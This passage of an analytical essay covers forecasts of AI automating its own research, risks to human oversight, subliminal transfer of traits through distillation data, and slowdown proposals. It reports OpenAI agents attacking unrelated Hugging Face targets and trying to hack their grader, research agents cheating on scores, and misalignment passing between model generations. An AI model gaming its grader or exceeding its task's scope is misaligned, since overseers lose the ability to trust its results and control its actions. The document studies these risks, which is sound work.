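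Full automation need not bring an overnight change either. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if the return to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast about 18 months after AI takes over all the research. A year's progress at the present pace would then take about five weeks. That is extremely fast, but the people in charge would have some months of warning.

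### The milestones of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known account of the change arriving in stages. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the group knew of no good scenario that followed events from start to finish.

The sequence starts with the superhuman coder and then the superhuman AI researcher. The scenario defines both by comparison with the best people at an AI company. The forecasters define the third milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, as an AI that exceeds the best researcher at a leading company by twice the gap between that researcher and a typical one. The last milestone is artificial superintelligence, a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. AI takes over tasks in stages, with coding before research judgement,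 but each milestone also makes the next arrive sooner.

Readers often took the year in the title *AI 2027* as the group's central forecast. *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication, but the scenario kept 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year. The two often differ because a forecaster may consider 2027 more likely than any other year and still think the event will probably come later.

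*AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December by AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, made a larger revision. It forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. A main reason was that the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. If partial automation helps little, people have to do more of the remaining work at close to their old pace, and the later milestones take longer to reach.

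Several newspapers made the revision look bigger than it was by comparing the old most likely year with the new median, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The definitions also changed. In 2025, the superhuman AI researcher only had to be faster than the best human and cheap enough to run in many copies. By the December update, it had to be 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many agents. Because the milestone is now harder, a later date doesn't necessarily mean that the forecasters expect slower progress.

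Since then the forecast dates have moved earlier. In mid-2026 AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines. By then it was forecasting the arrival of an "Automated Coder", a system so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. This applies Cotra's parity to one kind of work, and the engineers might still add something after that point. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the project's November 2026 update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

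Two reversals in about a year suggest that these dates depend heavily on a few uncertain inputs. One is how much a partly automated laboratory can speed up. The December revision cast doubt on a large speedup, but METR's October estimate indicates that one is possible.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures without giving dates. In the first, the trend stalls, perhaps because more compute and data don't produce good research judgement, or because the world runs short of chips and electricity. In the second, AI automates much of its own development while people set directions and judge results, and the gains compound. In the third, AI systems build their successors themselves, and the pace depends on compute and the discovery of more efficient methods.

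Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the capabilities it can measure has levelled off yet. It believes the evidence points to the scenario in which people keep setting directions. That seems a reasonable reading of the company's own records. But the three scenarios aren't exclusive. A laboratory could spend years in partial recursive self-improvement before moving on to full recursive self-improvement, or it could stall at the partial stage.

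One of Anthropic's claims about partial automation is hard to reconcile with Amdahl's law. Anthropic suggests that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, so each person would achieve 100 to 1,000 times as much. But it also describes setting directions as a single-digit percentage of the work. If people still do 5% of the original work and AI does the rest without taking any of their time, each person achieves 20 times as much. To achieve 100 times as much, they could do only 1% of the original work, and to achieve 1,000 times as much, only 0.1%. Anthropic's larger figures therefore require AI to take over most of the direction-setting as well, or to make people far quicker at it. Either scenario would be hard to distinguish from full recursive self-improvement.

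### Dated forecasts

Clark made the plainest forecast in May 2026, when he gave a chance of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor unaided. The forecast requires only the ability, so it could come true at a company that never let a system try. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his figure for 2027 as 30%. If that means by the end of 2027, and the later figure is exactly 60%, then the two figures imply a chance of about 43% that it will happen in 2028 if it hasn't happened before then.

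He also thinks that within a year or two of May 2026, someone may reach an intermediate milestone by showing a model training its successor from start to finish, probably with a model well behind the frontier. Anthropic's experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early Opus 4.8 doesn't qualify, because Sonnet 5 could only write training data.

OpenAI gave its dates as targets, without probabilities. It aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and said that month that it had one, but OpenAI itself had set the goal, defined it and judged the result. Its March 2028 target, an automated AI researcher, will be even harder for outsiders to check because it is defined more vaguely.

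In METR's forecasting pilot of August 2025, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at forecasting) 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. It is too early to score either group, but there is some evidence. About a year after the survey, Anthropic's pace on the capabilities index had risen from 15 to 29 points a year. If each doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 points, that rise amounts to going from 3.3 doublings a year to 6.4, or nearly twice as fast. This is only one company, and the best score across the industry has kept to its earlier trend.

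A September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Clark, cites tentative extrapolations suggesting that by mid-2028 AI will have automated research projects that take people months. Such a date could come from a simple calculation. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026, and doubling that every four months gives about 1,700 hours by mid-2028, or ten months of full-time work. But a time horizon is the length of task that a model completes only half the time, and the tasks used to measure it have clear goals, so reaching 1,700 hours would not amount to automating a ten-month research project. The paper says only that we should take full automation within a few years seriously.

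| Forecast | Date made | What it predicts | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge, science fiction writer | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years | Missed |
| METR's pilot | August 2025 | 8% to 20% chance that effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | Open |
| OpenAI's research intern | Before May 2026 | An intern by September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
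| Clark | May 2026 | No system that can build its successor in 2026 | Holding, with a month left |
| Clark | May 2026 | Such a system by the end of 2028, at 60% or more | Open |
| Cotra, as Clark reports her view | By May 2026 | Tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026, as a reasonable expectation | METR's tasks can't measure this |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Tasks of several weeks in 2027, if the trend holds | Open |
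| OpenAI's automated researcher | Restated September 2026 | March 2028 | Open |
| Chan, Winter and colleagues | September 2026 | Automation of months-long projects by mid-2028, on tentative extrapolations | Open |

The forecasts that have come due are weak evidence about the ones that matter most. Vinge's miss and Good's guess of 1978 show that people have been too early before, and OpenAI's successful forecast was about work under human direction. The forecasts still open are also not independent of one another. Clark helped write Anthropic's scenarios and the September paper, and Pachocki directs research at OpenAI, which has set itself the March 2028 target. They may know more than outsiders do, but their agreement is closer to one opinion than to several independent ones.

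ForkLog quotes Clark as saying that if AI development isn't fully automated by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current technological paradigm has some deficiency and that the field would need human invention to move forward.

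## What AI-led design would mean for human oversight

Human oversight could weaken long before any system builds its successor unaided, because people can go on approving a model's design after they have stopped understanding it. The usual concern is that as AI makes more of the design choices, people will review a smaller share of them, faults or unwanted aims will pass from one model to the next, and faster progress will leave less time to notice. According to Anthropic, the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and less understood with each generation, until people lose control.

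| Link | The least it requires | Evidence so far | What full autonomy would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes more design choices | People accept changes that AI proposed | Claude leads some of Anthropic's research tasks, but people set the questions | AI makes all the choices |
| People review a smaller share | Agents produce more than staff can read | Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic | Nobody has to approve anything |
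| Faults or aims pass on | A model writes or grades its successor's training data | Experiments on small models | No person checks the data |
| Less time to notice | Research speeds up | METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before | Computing power alone sets the pace |

Every link in the chain could occur with only partial recursive self-improvement, and the middle two could occur even if AI never chose a research question. Losing control altogether, however, requires either full autonomy or human checks that have become a formality, because people can break the chain at any point as long as they test each model and can refuse to build on it.

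### How much people can review

Suppose a laboratory's staff can properly examine 100 proposed changes for each new model. Suppose also that 2% of changes have a serious fault and that examination catches 80% of these faults. If people propose 100 changes, 0.4 faults get through on average. If AI agents propose 1,000, about 18 get through, nearly all of them among the 900 changes nobody examined.

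Automated review would help, since Claude can catch bugs that Anthropic's own engineers miss. It would have caught a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. At that rate, about 12 of the 18 faults would remain, and getting that number back to 0.4 would require catching about 98% of them. The bugs behind those incidents also eventually broke something, whereas a badly chosen reinforcement learning task may break nothing and only make the next model slightly more willing to cheat.

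Staff could review a smaller share of changes without losing control if they knew which changes mattered most and spent their time on those. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks", and they don't understand why and realise they no longer know what they have been doing. This is a single anecdote, but it describes someone who could no longer pick out the important changes.

### Traits that pass through training data

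Developers often train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", a technique called distillation. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that distillation passes abilities from one generation of models to the next, and warns that it could pass on harmful dispositions too.

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass from one model to another through data with no visible connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. They had a teacher model that preferred owls continue lists of numbers, and filtered out everything except the numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. According to the summary of these results in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned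 teacher.

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. When the student learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, its weights also move towards the teacher's in other respects. The team found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a single internal direction that biases its behaviour in the same way as the teacher's trait.

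In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA reduces the compute needed for training by adjusting a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named the wolf as its favourite animal about 50% of the time when tested with the standard instructions it had seen in training, and 13% without them. The rate before training was 9%.

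Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got a different result in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained all the weights of a small model, and the preference still passed from teacher to student. It also passed between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, though much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students preferred the animal more than any student in the comparison group did, and the typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. Between two different architectures, 14% of students did, with a typical gain of 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also finds much weaker transfer between different models.

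Tang and colleagues then replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. In one family of models, students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. Someone checking that data for suspicious content would find nothing, because the signal is in how often each number appears.

Askin and colleagues tested whether misalignment, a more serious trait than a liking for wolves, passes from a teacher model to its student. In one of their methods, the student writes its own answers and the teacher only indicates how likely it would have been to write each word. Misalignment still passed, and more strongly than when the student copied the teacher's text. Developers therefore need to know whether the teacher is aligned, in addition to checking the text.

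These experiments leave out the most important case, a frontier model trained from new random weights with a misaligned predecessor's help. Askin and colleagues used LoRA, models of 7 to 14 billion weights, and students that started from the same model as their teacher. Tang and colleagues trained all the weights, but their models were much smaller and the traits they tested were harmless preferences. On the present evidence, hidden transfer to a frontier model trained from new random weights would probably be weak. It could be stronger if a developer built two releases in a row from the same pretrained network.

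A model can also pass faults to its successor without any hidden signal. If it grades the successor's answers and rewards confidence over accuracy, the successor will learn to sound confident, whatever its starting weights.

### Agents that game their scores

A research agent that cheats on its score could put a bad method into the next model. Agents in the automated alignment studies sometimes cheated, but the most serious case of 2026 came from a cybersecurity test. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored them.

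Removing examples of reward gaming from the training data may not prevent misalignment. Askin and colleagues cite a study of a developer's production training in which researchers filtered out the episodes where the model had gamed its reward, but models trained on the remaining episodes still became misaligned.

None of this shows that cheating has damaged a real successor. The alignment agents worked on small models, monitoring caught their tricks, and the Hugging Face swarm wasn't designing anything. We also can't estimate how often agents cheat without being caught.

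### Whether faults would grow or fade

Suppose a model misbehaves in one task out of 1,000. If each successor misbehaves twice as often as the model that helped to build it, the seventh successor misbehaves in about one task out of eight. If each misbehaves half as often, the seventh successor's rate is below one in 100,000. Nobody has measured this ratio for a series of real models, and it could change from one generation to the next.

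The hopeful case is that m will be below 1. Anthropic thinks that models with good enough alignment and research taste might discover alignment methods that people haven't found, or be wise enough to stop development if they find none. Some evidence supports this. Agents have already outperformed untested human ideas at correcting known failures in small models. Askin and colleagues found that aligned data on almost any topic, or an aligned teacher, restored good behaviour in their misaligned models, so good traits can be passed on too.

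But researchers in those experiments knew what was wrong and could measure whether they had fixed it. The case for optimism is weakest for faults that no test detects, because neither people nor agents would know what to correct. A model with an unwanted aim might also be doing the alignment research. Anthropic itself says that we may fail to build the tools needed to detect whether misalignment is growing or shrinking.

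The faster research moves, the less time people would have to check the models. At two generations a year, seven generations would take three and a half years. At six a year, they would take 14 months, and a two-month test of one model would finish just as the next model arrived.

### If one developer pulled ahead

Faster research could also widen one company's lead. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose one company is three months ahead when AI doubles that company's pace of progress. If its rival reaches the same point three months later and also speeds up, the gap stays at three months but now represents six months of progress at the old pace. If the rival never speeds up, after a year the leader is ahead by 15 months of progress at the old pace.

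The leader's advantage would matter more because the leader could do much more with few people. Anthropic warns that small organisations with powerful AI could monitor whole populations, or manipulate people through influence campaigns tailored to each person. Until now such projects have needed many employees, some of whom might tell the press or refuse to take part.

The supply of chips would limit a company's lead, since its agents would still need them to test their ideas. Rivals can also hire its staff, learn from its released models and automate their own research. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto, who writes about AI, thought in September that other companies would struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that by 18 November Google had released four Gemini 4 models and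 claimed that the latest ranked first on an index of coding agents. That is some evidence against a runaway lead so far, though a ranking of released models can't show what a company keeps for its own use.

### Proposals to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic said a credible slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. Each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped, and they would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

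The main difficulty with a coordinated pause is verifying it, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and their inputs have many other uses. Arms control treaties have solved comparable problems, but the inspection systems and trust took decades to build. One laboratory could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change who was in the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likewise describes companies that increasingly agree a slowdown may be necessary but cannot risk slowing down alone.

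In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi pointed out that the statement didn't yet ask anyone to slow down, but he took it as a sign that many signatories were terrified of how fast things would go.

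Amodei went further in September and argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. He cited the Hugging Face attack and the acceleration in AI progress, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing role in building AI. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

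He also answered the old objection that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. He agreed that this was true in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Researchers can now study such behaviour directly, and he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

### What has come of them

The first step, embedding evaluators, has progressed the most. Anthropic has started working with them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. But thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

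Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies could then still use unreleased models to build their successors.

Governments have done less. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". The two countries have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

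Anthropic has therefore acted mostly alone. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional staff to alignment, security and safeguards. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that it also delayed full internal use of one frontier model, which bears more directly on the feedback loop than withholding a release.

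The 14-day wait before a developer may use a new model to help improve later ones would make a 180-day development cycle only 8% longer, even if all research stopped during the wait. If automation cut the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would make it 47% longer, and the 90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to consider would make it four times as long. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and the comparison fits because the wait has more effect on a faster cycle. In practice, the effect would be smaller because researchers would keep working with older models. Safety research is also exempt, and it may be hard to separate from work that makes models more capable.

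### Those who reject the plan

Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments before training, let the government block unsafe models, and make companies meet safety thresholds before going further. Some critics think his plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. thezvi supports most of Amodei's measures but doubts that audits will have any effect, because a company could write one risk report to satisfy the law and base its decisions on another. He also thinks Amodei doesn't explain why he believes careful engineering can make such systems safe.

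Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He says it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay the benefits, which he expects to include cures for most major diseases. The first reason hardly applies to a verifiable pause that includes China. thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would support such a pause.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects regulation to favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers and would help write the rules. Limiting the law to the largest developers would spare small companies the cost, but those developers could still shape the rules. Amodei's speed limit would at least fall hardest on companies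 whose models advance the frontier, including his own.

Others see the warnings as marketing. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors how powerful it is, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when the September essay appeared. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that these companies are calling for restraint while raising money to build more capable systems. The suspicion is reasonable, but Amodei could have a commercial motive and still be right about the risk. The 1,224 employees who signed in July also included people at competing companies. Delaying a model by at least six weeks is expensive, which makes marketing a less likely explanation unless the model would have been late anyway. The embedded evaluators are in a position to check whether it would have been.
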